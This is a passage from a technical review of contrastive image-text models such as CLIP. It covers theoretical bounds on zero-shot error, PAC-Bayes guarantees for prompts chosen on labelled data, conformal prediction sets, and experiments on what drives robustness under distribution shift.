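Suppose the root is "dog" or "cat", each with probability 0.5. If the image gives a 90% probability of "dog" and the caption gives 80%, the sum is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2)/0.5 = 1.48, so this image and caption occur together 1.48 times as often as they would by chance. Belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities up the tree from the leaves, can compute the probabilities of the root.

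Oko and colleagues proved that transformers of manageable size can approximate belief propagation. They used this result to bound the number of training pairs needed, covering every step from pretraining to zero-shot classification. The bounds apply to transformers that minimise the training loss, but the proof does not show that gradient descent finds such transformers. In simulations with data from the tree model, transformers trained with Adam came close to the optimum and behaved much like belief propagation. Oko and colleagues acknowledge that the tree model may not capture the complexity of real images and text. *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (2025) extends approximate sufficiency to other measures of divergence and other contrastive losses.

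### Direct and indirect prediction

Oko and colleagues assume that prompts are drawn from the true captions of each class and that the caption contains everything the image reveals about the label. Mehta and Harchaoui call these prompts and task data idealised, and their own theorem has a separate error term for the failure of each assumption.

They write *P* for the distribution of the task data, *Q* for that of the pretraining data and ρ for that of the user's prompts. For a task with two classes, the direct predictor is the probability of class 1 given the image, which one could learn from unlimited labelled examples:

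$$\eta_*(x)=P(\text{class }1\mid x)$$

Zero-shot classification has no labelled examples, so it has to go through text. The indirect predictor works out which captions would accompany the image, and then which class the prompts associate with each caption:

$$\eta_\rho(x)=\sum_z Q(z\mid x)\,\rho(\text{class }1\mid z)$$

For example, suppose we want to sort photographs of cranes into birds and machines, which are equally common. On the web, 60% of the photographs of each kind are captioned "a crane", and the rest have captions that make the kind clear. The table gives the predicted probability of "bird".

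| | Direct predictor | Indirect, prompts that match real captions | Indirect, prompts that treat "a crane" as a bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photo of a bird** | 1 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1 |
| **Photo of a machine** | 0 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |

With matching prompts, the indirect predictor is less certain than the direct one but still classifies every photograph correctly. With the biased prompts, it classifies every machine as a bird, even though the encoders are the same.

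Mehta and Harchaoui proved that, up to a constant factor, the average squared difference between the two predictors is at most the sum of two quantities:

$$\underbrace{\sum_z P(z)\sum_{x,y}P(x\mid z)P(y\mid z)\Big(\frac{P(x,y\mid z)}{P(x\mid z)P(y\mid z)}-1\Big)^2}_{\text{residual dependence}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_z P(z)\big(\rho(1\mid z)-P(1\mid z)\big)^2}_{\text{prompt bias}}$$

Residual dependence measures how much the image still reveals about the label once the caption is known. In the example, the image adds nothing about the label when the caption is clear. The caption "a crane" gives no information about the kind of crane, but the photograph determines it, so the inner sum for this caption is 1 and the residual dependence is 0.6. Prompt bias measures how much the relation between text and labels in the prompts differs from the real one. It is zero for the matching prompts and 0.6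 × (1 − 0.5)² = 0.15 for the biased ones. The actual squared difference between the predictors is 0.09 with matching prompts and 0.18 with biased ones.

The two terms come from changing the direct predictor into the indirect one in two steps. The first step replaces the probability of the label given both image and caption with its probability given the caption alone, which introduces the residual dependence term. The second replaces the real link between captions and labels with the link given by the prompts, which introduces the prompt bias term.

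Task images usually have no captions, so the theorem uses a hypothetical caption for each. It assumes that a given image has the same probability of receiving each caption in the task as on the web. Birds may be more common in the task, but a given photograph of a bird must be equally likely to be captioned "a crane" in both.

Some earlier theories of learning from a few labelled examples assume that an image and its caption are independent given the label. Mehta and Harchaoui consider this unrealistic, because a photograph and its caption can share details, such as a sofa, that the label "cat" does not explain. Their theorem does not require exact independence, and the residual dependence is low when the image and the label are nearly independent given the caption.

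### The cost of finite data and few prompts

A real model only estimates the indirect predictor, from *N* training pairs and *M* prompts in total. One way is to learn the ratio *r* of how often an image and a text occur together to how often they would by chance, then average it over the prompts. Apart from logarithmic factors, Mehta and Harchaoui bound the squared estimation error by terms of order

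$$N^{-b/(b+1)}+\frac{C}{M}+\chi^2(\rho_Z\,\Vert\,Q_Z)$$

where *b* is at least 1 and is larger when *r* is smoother. With *b* = 1 and *N* = 400 million, the term for training pairs is 0.00005. With *C* = 1 and 100 prompts, the term for prompts is 0.01, so the prompts contribute far more to the error.

The last term measures how much the text of the prompts differs from that of the pretraining captions, regardless of their labels, and it can be very large. Suppose a user has 1,000 equally weighted prompts, and each makes up one in 100 million pretraining captions. Then χ² is about 1,000 × (0.001)²/10⁻⁸, or 100,000. The squared difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for a short list of fixed prompts, even if the classifier ranks the classes correctly.

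Another method estimates the average of any function of the caption given the image, and uses the prompts to learn which class goes with each text. Its bound has no χ² term, but the prompt error shrinks more slowly as the number of prompts *M* grows. In one case the bound allows, the error scales as the cube root of 1/*M* rather than as 1/*M*. For 100 prompts, these factors are 0.22 and 0.01.

Both bounds are for kernel methods, whose statistical errors are well understood, and not for neural networks. Mehta and Harchaoui use them as examples and note that bounds for other methods could take their place. Converting the error on web images to the error on task images also requires a limit on how much the two distributions differ. The analysis justifies averaging the text vectors of a class when the inner product approximates *r*, as it does at the optimum of the spectral loss. At the optimum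 of CLIP's InfoNCE loss, the similarity instead gives the logarithm of *r*, so Oko and colleagues' average of e^*S* is a better match.

### Experiments with prompts

Mehta and Harchaoui first varied residual dependence in a two-class simulation, keeping the relation between images and labels fixed. As residual dependence fell towards zero, the accuracy of the indirect predictor approached that of the direct one, as did the accuracy of CLIP models and of models trained with VICReg, a method that uses no negatives.

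To study prompt bias, they used ImageNet photographs that still had their original captions from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They classified photographs in three tasks of 50 classes each, and compared 18 standard templates such as "a photo of a dog" with real captions of other photographs in the same class. Real captions did better once there were about ten per class, and accuracy levelled off at about 100 captions per class. The largest gain was almost 15 percentage points, for a small CLIP model trained on 15 million pairs.

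That model's training captions also came from Flickr, so prompts in the same style may have suited it especially well. Choosing real captions by class requires labels, so the method can't be used for a new task that has none. Still, the experiment shows that better prompts can greatly improve accuracy without changing the encoders.

A language model can write prompts without using labels. Mehta and Harchaoui used Llama 3 to write many descriptions of each class for five datasets. Accuracy levelled off at between 20 and 60 descriptions per class, depending on the dataset. On a dataset of textures, the generated descriptions raised top-five accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points over the standard templates for two of the three models. But on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, the single template "a photo of a ..., a type of flower" often did better than the generated descriptions. This fits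 the theory, in which more prompts reduce the estimation error but leave the prompt bias unchanged.

### Quantities that nobody can compute

Each theorem about tasks contains at least one quantity that depends on unknown distributions.

| Result | Part of the chain it covers | What remains unknown for a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | From training pairs to loss on new pairs, and from that loss to ranking | The lowest possible loss |
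| Zhang and colleagues | From training pairs to a linear classifier trained with labels | How often captions and images differ in class, and how well captions link images |
| Chen and colleagues | From training batches to expected loss, and from that loss to zero-shot error | The shared features, and the margin of the best encoders and its exceptions |
| Oko and colleagues | From loss to zero-shot error, and the whole chain for tree-shaped data | The lowest possible loss, and whether the caption contains all that the image reveals about the label |
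| Mehta and Harchaoui | From captions and prompts to zero-shot error, with estimation error for kernel methods | Residual dependence and prompt bias |

A developer can measure the loss on held-out pairs, but the theorems use its excess over the lowest possible loss. With many negatives, that minimum depends on the mutual information between all web images and their captions, which nobody knows. A loss of 0.5 could mean that the model is poor, or that the captions are too vague for any model to do better.

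Calculating residual dependence and prompt bias requires the joint distribution of images, labels and captions for the task. One could estimate prompt bias from a collection such as the captioned ImageNet photographs, where every image has a caption and a label. But anyone with labelled images from the task can measure the zero-shot error directly.

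## Error bounds computed for real CLIP classifiers

With labelled images from a task, we can calculate a guarantee that doesn't depend on the unknown quantities in the theorems on zero-shot error, and that applies to a real CLIP classifier. If nobody used those images to choose the classifier, the simple bound for a finished model is enough. But people often try many prompts on the same images and keep the best, so the error they measure may be lower than the true error.

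### A bound for prompts chosen with labelled images

In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied a PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bound to the choice of prompts. Such a bound starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible classifier before anyone looks at the labelled data. CLIP's encoders stay fixed, so a classifier is a list of prompts, one per class, and each prompt is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). The prior is the probability that the language model LLaMA-7B gives to those strings.

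The simple bound for a list of possible models gives each model an equal share of the allowed failure probability δ. If a classifier θ instead gets the share δ*P*(θ), where *P* is the prior, the shares still add up to at most δ, and likely classifiers get a smaller penalty than unlikely ones. The version that Akinwande and colleagues used is

$$R(\theta)\;\le\; r(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{-\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(\theta_{c,j}\mid\theta_{c,<j})+\log(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}}$$

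Here *R* is the error on new images, *r* is the error on the *n* labelled images, and θ with subscripts *c* and *j* is token *j* of the prompt for class *c*. The double sum with its minus sign is the negative log-likelihood of the prompts, in nats. A token with a probability of 5% adds about three nats.

ImageNet has about 1.28 million labelled training images and 1,000 classes, so one five-token prompt per class makes 5,000 tokens in total. A uniform prior over 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of CLIP's vocabulary, contributes 10.8 nats per token, for a total of about 54,000 nats and a penalty of about 0.15, or 15 percentage points. If the language model prior contributes three nats per token instead, the total is 15,000 nats and the penalty is about 0.08. By comparison, counting all of a large model's parameters gave a vacuous bound.

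The table gives results for a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) at 99% confidence. The earlier bounds are from Lotfi and colleagues (2022).

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the labelled images used | 2.3% | 14.2% | 24.3% |
| Test error | 2.8% | 18.0% | 25.6% |
| **Bound, language-model prior** | **6.3%** | **26.6%** | **31.9%** |
| Bound, uniform prior | 12.8% | 47.1% | 44.8% |
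| Earlier bound, prior independent of the data | 58.2% | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| Earlier bound, prior fitted to part of the data | 16.6% | 44.4% | 40.9% |

The new bounds are 3.5 to 8.6 percentage points above the test error. The earlier bounds are for networks trained on the dataset itself, whereas CLIP's encoders were already good at recognising images before the labelled data was used. The bounds therefore improved mostly because there was little left to choose using that data.

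The ImageNet prompts were written by hand. For the other two datasets, a greedy search built the prompts one token at a time, always adding the token that gave the highest accuracy on the labelled images. Even so, the search overfitted little. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced some labels with random ones, accuracy on the labelled images fell along with test accuracy, because the search could not find prompts that fitted the false labels. Prompts did not need to be readable to classify images well. A search limited to English words produced strings of obscure words with a test error of only 3.3% on CIFAR-10.

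### Two conditions on the bound

The first condition is that labelled examples from the target task are available and were sampled independently from the same source as the new images. A bound computed from labelled photographs, for example, does not apply to sketches.

The second is that the image encoder never saw those examples in training. If it did, the encoder itself depends on the labelled data, and the bound would also have to count the other encoders that training could have produced. OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training images, so Akinwande and colleagues could not check this. They note that OpenAI, in its own analysis, found that overlap between training and test data had only a small effect on accuracy. That makes a large error in the bound less likely but doesn't make the bound formally valid.

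A user who can set aside labelled images can get a tighter bound. With 50,000 images not used to choose the prompts, the simple bound adds only about 0.7 percentage points to the measured error at 99% confidence, which would put the ImageNet error at no more than 26.3% instead of 31.9%. The PAC-Bayes bound is more useful for explaining why choosing prompts on labelled data causes so little overfitting, though, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot explain why CLIP's encoders work well.

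### Bounds from a few hundred labels

With 20 labelled images per class, the bound for searched prompts rises to 63.4% on CIFAR-10 and 63.7% on CIFAR-100, against test errors of 13.8% and 36.7%. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors had much lower test errors, 3.8% and 19.8%, but its PAC-Bayes bounds were above 250%, so a classifier with a better bound can be less accurate.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, criticise the 2023 bounds for being non-vacuous only when data are plentiful. That is a little too harsh, since a bound of 63.4% from 200 images is loose but not vacuous. To get a better prior, they give the language model a description of the task before calculating the probability of a prompt.

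They tested this on prompts that ask a language model to detect hate speech, using 150–300 examples. The description reduced the complexity of one handwritten prompt from 39.6 to 26.9 nats. A search that minimised the bound then found "Is this hate speech?", which had a complexity of 17.4 nats. Its error bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%.

They did not test CLIP, but the idea applies directly, because the PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior chosen without using the labelled examples. Suppose a description of the task reduced the negative log-probability of ImageNet prompts from three nats per token to two. The penalty would fall from about 0.61 to 0.50 with 20 images per class, but only from about 0.08 to 0.06 with the full training set.

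Another approach limits the choice of model weights instead of prompts. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, took seven CLIP models fine-tuned for other tasks and added up their parameters in learned proportions. In the simplest version, 100 labelled examples determine just one proportion per model, so the penalty does not depend on each model's 88 million parameters. For handwritten digits, the bound was 48.6% and the test error was 24.6%.

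Choosing separate proportions for every layer cut the digit error to 11.3% but made the bound vacuous. Kim and colleagues then used half of the examples to choose the prior and the other half to calculate the bound, which came to 30.9% with a test error of 11.7%. Akinwande and colleagues, following Lotfi and colleagues, object that bounds with such priors work much like a held-out validation set and so explain little about generalisation. These bounds can still be better certificates, and in Kim and colleagues' comparison they were usually tighter than those from holding out half the examples. The guarantees apply to a classifier that draws its proportions at random for each image, though a version with fixed proportions had only slightly looser bounds. The main results leave out three of the eight datasets, on which merging did not work.

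Neither paper recalculated the bounds for CIFAR or ImageNet, so the 2023 figures still stand for prompts.

### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, called the coverage, instead of bounding the error of a single answer.

Suppose a user has 99 labelled wildlife photographs, called the calibration set, and wants 90% coverage. For each photograph, the user calculates a score, which can be 1 minus the probability CLIP gives to the true species. The threshold is the 90th smallest score, say 0.85. For a new photograph, the set includes every species whose score is at most 0.85, meaning a probability of at least 0.15. If CLIP gives 0.55 to fox, 0.30 to dog and 0.10 to badger, the set is fox and dog. In general, with *N* calibration images and an allowed failure rate α, the threshold is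 the *k*-th smallest score, where

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The proof needs only exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration images and the new image would be equally likely to appear in any order. The score of the new photograph's true species is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. It is one of the 90 smallest with probability 90%, and in that case the set contains the true species. (Ties can only raise the coverage.)

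This argument holds even if CLIP is inaccurate, but a poor model needs larger prediction sets. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration photographs, the coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz, 2025) tested the method on 15 datasets with a CLIP model whose average accuracy was 63.8%. Average coverage was within 0.1 percentage points of the 90% target. The sets averaged 5.5 labels with the score from the example and 9.9 with APS (adaptive prediction sets), which sums the probabilities of all classes ranked above the true one. At 95% coverage, these averages rose to 10.2 and 16.9.

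### Adapting the model without losing coverage

Adapting CLIP to the task should make the prediction sets smaller, but training on the calibration labels breaks exchangeability. In the extreme case, the adapted model memorises the calibration images and gives each true label a probability near 1. The threshold is then so strict that the sets for new images leave out many correct labels.

The simplest solution is to use separate labelled images for adaptation and calibration. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025) does this for a method that learns how to combine predictions from altered copies of an image. In its tests under distribution shift, prediction sets became 14% smaller on average without losing coverage. However, users with few labelled images may not have enough for both.

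Conf-OT, the method of Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, adapts the predictions for calibration and test images together, without using the label of any individual image. It puts all the similarities between images and classes in one table and rescales the rows and columns until every image has equal weight and each class has the total expected from its frequency. It then separates the two groups of images and calculates the threshold. With the score from the example, the average set shrank from 5.5 to 4.4 labels, and coverage stayed at 90%.

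Calibration and test images remain exchangeable if a procedure treats them identically. Conf-OT does not quite do so, because it estimates the class frequencies from the calibration labels alone. A version that assumes equal frequencies does, but its prediction sets averaged 5.3 labels, hardly fewer than without adaptation. Most of the improvement with this score therefore came from estimating the class frequencies, a step the exact proof does not cover, although measured coverage did not appear to suffer.

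Other methods can raise accuracy while breaking the coverage guarantee, so better accuracy is not evidence that the guarantee still holds. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, compared ways of adapting medical image-text models on nine datasets. TransCLIP, which groups similar images together, raised accuracy from 50.1% to 54.8%, but coverage fell from 89.4% to 72.6%. Their own method, which makes predictions more confident while keeping class frequencies close to those of the calibration set, raised accuracy to 55.2% with coverage of 89.8%.

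Full conformal adaptation uses the same labelled examples to fit the classifier and to calibrate it. In *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) try every possible label in turn for each new image. They add the image to the labelled examples with that label, refit a classifier on the enlarged set, and keep the label if the image's score is not unusually high compared with the others. When the trial label is the true one, this procedure treats the new image exactly like the labelled examples, so the ranking argument applies.

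This requires one refit per class for every image. With ordinary training, 30,000 skin images in 16 classes would take about 23 hours. A formula that mixes each class's text vector with its labelled image vectors reduces the time per image from 2.8 to 0.03 seconds. Prediction sets were up to 27% smaller than without adaptation, at similar coverage. Coverage missed the target on some datasets even without adaptation, which the researchers attribute partly to test images coming from different patients.

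### When the new images come from elsewhere

Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* They found APS the most reliable score under distribution shift and concluded that it kept its coverage in several difficult settings. Sharma and Dutta (2026) got less reassuring results from a broader test of image-text models in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* They calibrated APS for 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applied it to other images of the same classes.

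| New images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Sketches | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Art and other renditions (200 classes) | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Photographs selected to be difficult (200 classes) | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

Coverage for some classes was also far below the average. On sketches, 10–12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0%. Conf-OT raised average coverage on sketches to 89–90% but left the worst class at 0%. Raising the target coverage to 99.9% brought CLIP's worst class only to 31%, and the prediction sets then contained an average of 453 of the 1,000 classes.

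Sharma and Dutta could not identify the failing classes in advance from the ordinary photographs. For CLIP, a class's coverage on sketches correlated strongly with its accuracy on sketches (0.70), but hardly at all with its accuracy on photographs (0.14). Calibrating each class separately helped considerably but required labelled sketches for every class.

Without labels from the new source, a guarantee needs some other link to the old source. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) uses unlabelled pairs of observations, such as recordings of the same scene by two sensors, to transfer labelled calibration data from one source to the other. The guaranteed coverage depends on the measurable mismatch that remains after the transfer. A user could collect such pairs by mounting a new wildlife camera next to the old one, but an ordinary folder of unlabelled sketches does not contain them.

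## Controlled experiments on accuracy under distribution shift

Coverage guarantees calibrated on photographs can fail on sketches, but CLIP still classifies sketches far better than earlier models. In 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reported that zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift by up to 75%. Most of this advantage disappeared when OpenAI fitted a classifier to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet labels.

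Models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better on unfamiliar images too, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. Effective robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy β that ImageNet-trained classifiers of equal standard accuracy typically reach:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, estimate that an ImageNet-trained classifier with 68% standard accuracy gets about 14% on sketches. A CLIP model with the same standard accuracy that gets 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 31 percentage points, the difference between the two sketch accuracies.

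CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its data, its captions and its loss, so comparing them on benchmarks measures the difference in their accuracy under distribution shift but doesn't show what caused it. In controlled experiments, researchers retrain models with one of these factors changed and the others held as constant as possible.

### Data, captions and loss

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested the possible causes of CLIP's robustness separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Earlier work had already ruled out training set size, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

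"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, using the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. A CLIP model trained on the images with this text had about the same effective robustness as an ordinary classifier trained on the same images with class labels. Both had far lower effective robustness than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP training from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

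They then removed most of the language from a dataset on which CLIP *is* robust, a collection of 15 million captioned Flickr images. They trained an encoder on the images alone with SimCLR, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, and its effective robustness was similar.

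The choice of prompts did not explain CLIP's robustness, and models trained on ImageNet with image-only contrastive methods had little or no robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness, though they did not identify which property of that distribution matters.

### When contrastive training relies less on a misleading feature

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that captions and the loss contribute more than this. They proved that both can help for linear encoders trained with the linear loss of Nakada and colleagues.

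Suppose the task is to tell cows (+1) from camels (−1). Each photograph has a reliable feature, the animal's appearance, which varies around +1 or −1 with variance σ². It also has a misleading feature, the background, which is close to +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The background matches the animal with probability *p* close to 1 in training, but the two are independent in the test.

A supervised linear classifier relies on the background because it varies less and so appears more reliable. Xue and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that the classifier's test accuracy is at most two thirds overall, and at most one third on photographs with the "wrong" background.

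After contrastive training, the similarity of an image and a caption is approximately a sum of products of their features, weighted by how strongly those features vary together in the training pairs. If the prompt "cow" implies nothing about the background, the model chooses "cow" when

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{animal}}+(2p-1)\,z_{\text{background}}>0$$

With σ = 1 and *p* close to 1, the weights are 2 and 1. For a cow on sand, the left side averages 2 − 1 = 1 with a standard deviation of 2, so the answer is right 69% of the time. For a cow on grass, this rises to 93%, making the average accuracy 81%. No classifier could average more than about 84%.

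Xue and colleagues call this mechanism intra-class contrasting. Captions of other cows serve as negatives for a photograph of a cow, so the encoders have to distinguish individual cows, which increases the weight on the animal's appearance. This works only if the captions describe those differences. If they say only "cow" or "camel", the weight on the animal falls from 2 to 1, and accuracy for cows on sand falls to 50%. Describing the grass in more detail makes no difference.

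The second mechanism, inter-class feature sharing, lets a model learn about one class from details in the captions of other classes' images. If every photograph labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a supervised classifier may treat green as a defining feature of trees. But if a photograph of a wolf has a bare tree in the background and the caption mentions it, a contrastively trained model can learn that trees need not be green.

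In the model for this case there are 2*m* classes. The misleading feature is α times as strong as the reliable one, and features of other classes appear in the background at a fraction β of their usual strength. The similarity to the prompt "tree" is then

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\beta^2}{m}\,z_{\text{tree}}+\frac{\alpha}{m}\,z_{\text{green}}$$

The term (*m* − 1)β² comes from trees in photographs of other classes. Those photographs add nothing to the weight on green, because trees and greenness are independent in them. Zero-shot accuracy is 100% if

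$$1+(m-1)\beta^2>\alpha^2\,\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta}$$

With α = 10 and β = 1/3, supervised accuracy is at most 60%, but contrastive training needs more than 3,584 classes to satisfy this condition. With 10,000 classes, captions would have to mention each background feature at least 36% of the time. Below that rate, accuracy is at most 50%.

The proofs also depend on unbiased prompts. If the prompt "cow" implied grass as strongly as it implied a cow, accuracy for cows on sand in the first example would fall from 69% to 63%.

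### Do real captions help?

A theorem can establish when captions would help, but experiments are needed to check whether actual captions meet its conditions. Xue and colleagues began with an artificial task, separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9. In training, 99.5% of the digits in each group had a background in one of three shades of that group's colour. In the test, the colours were random. As the theorem predicts, contrastive training beat supervised training when the "captions" (vectors of numbers) specified the exact digit, and specifying the exact shade made little difference.

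Further experiments used real captions from MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions, training small networks on top of frozen encoders and testing them on six shifted versions of ImageNet. Contrastive models had higher effective robustness than supervised ones, and replacing the captions with class labels reduced it. However, the contrastive models had lower standard accuracy, so the two kinds of model had similar accuracy on the shifted images. In a separate experiment with encoders trained from scratch, effective robustness fell when items from the same class were no longer used as negatives in the loss.

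Poor captions could explain part of the disagreement with Fang and colleagues. When they replaced their Flickr text with templates such as "a photo of a ...", ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, so the original text may have contained more noise than useful detail. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) also points to evidence that captions help when they are descriptive and consistent and the dataset is large. But Fang and colleagues' other experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a classifier fine-tuned on labels was about as robust as CLIP.

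### Removing similar images and whole styles

If the training data are the main cause, CLIP may simply have seen images very similar to the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found that 3.1% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 69% on sketches with duplicates in its training data and 35% on those with no similar image there.

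Researchers tested how much CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends on training images that closely resemble the test sketches. Starting from a 200-million-image version of LAION plus the ImageNet training set, they removed every image more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was. Retraining without these 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the 14% expected of an ImageNet classifier. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

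The pruned data still contained many sketches of other things. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a team with some of the same members removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, "renditions" (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous, and used most of them to train a classifier that sorted the unlabelled images. This produced sets of 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

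| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The strict filter also discarded most ambiguous images, but this alone is unlikely to have caused the drop on renditions, since adding renditions back was enough to restore accuracy (second row). The relative drop in accuracy was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

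Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues present this result as a direct challenge to the 2023 study, but the two studies define "unfamiliar" differently. The 2023 study counted a sketch of a dog as unfamiliar if the training data had no close match for it, even if the data included sketches of cats. In the 2024 study, the training data contained almost no sketches. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that CLIP needs examples of a style but not close copies of the test images. The later result undermines the idea that a large, varied collection of photographs alone would make CLIP robust to new styles.

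### Sketches of cats and photographs of dogs

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP can recognise a class in an unfamiliar style, such as a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. They used DomainNet, a collection of the same object classes in several styles. They trained CLIP models on photographs of all classes plus different sets of images in other styles, keeping the training sets comparable in size. They then tested the models on sketches of held-out classes, with all of DomainNet's classes as possible answers.

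| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of held-out classes |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of the other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of the other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches including the held-out classes | 44.3% |

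Training on other styles improved accuracy on sketches even when the training data contained no sketches. Training on sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help, perhaps because the model learned to assign any sketch to one of those classes. Using sketches from outside DomainNet avoids this error, though partly because the classes the model would wrongly predict are no longer among the possible answers.

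Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP stayed accurate in the 2023 pruning experiment by combining familiar objects with a familiar style. Their results suggest this ability is real but limited. On quick doodles, a model trained on a wide range of styles reached 50.7% accuracy for classes it had seen as doodles and 1.7% for the rest. Removing the names of styles from the captions brought the final vectors for doodles closer to those for other images, but accuracy on classes the model had not seen as doodles fell to 0.7%. The encoder still processed doodles differently in its intermediate layers, which may be why it could not apply what it had learned from other styles.

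Ordinary classifiers also benefited from more varied styles, which supports Fang and colleagues' emphasis on data. But CLIP was consistently more accurate under shift, and Kempf and colleagues attribute this to richer captions. These models were trained on roughly half a million to 10 million images, so the size of either effect could differ at web scale.

### Rare concepts

An image can also be unfamiliar because it shows something rare in the training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted the image-text pairs in pretraining datasets that had each of 4,029 concepts in both the caption and the image. For CLIP models trained on four datasets of 3 million to 400 million pairs, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 therefore raises accuracy about as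 much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

Researchers tested whether models are more accurate on common concepts only because the training data contain more images like the test images. They removed the 50 million most similar images from a 200-million-image dataset and used a model trained on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially but was still higher for more common concepts. Accuracy also increased with concept frequency in models trained on 30 million synthetic image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts.

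They then collected 130,000 test images of 290 rare concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet, and the gap was smaller for larger models. But many rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, just as identifying a bird's species is harder than recognising a bird. They did not change how often a concept appeared in the training data and then retrain the models, so their results are weaker evidence about cause than the experiments that removed images.

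This is compatible with the results on styles, because a model can have seen thousands of sketches and still have seen few wormsnakes.

### New combinations of familiar objects

No dataset can contain every combination of objects, so it matters whether a model can recognise familiar objects in new combinations. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found that CLIP largely can. They selected captions and images containing objects that had each appeared in pretraining but never all together. CLIP did about as well on these combinations as on known ones when searching for images by caption, and slightly worse when searching for captions by image.

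Success depended on the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. If one object appears a million times and another 100 times, the mean is only 10,000, so the rare object makes success on the pair less likely. One would expect this if CLIP recognises each object separately.

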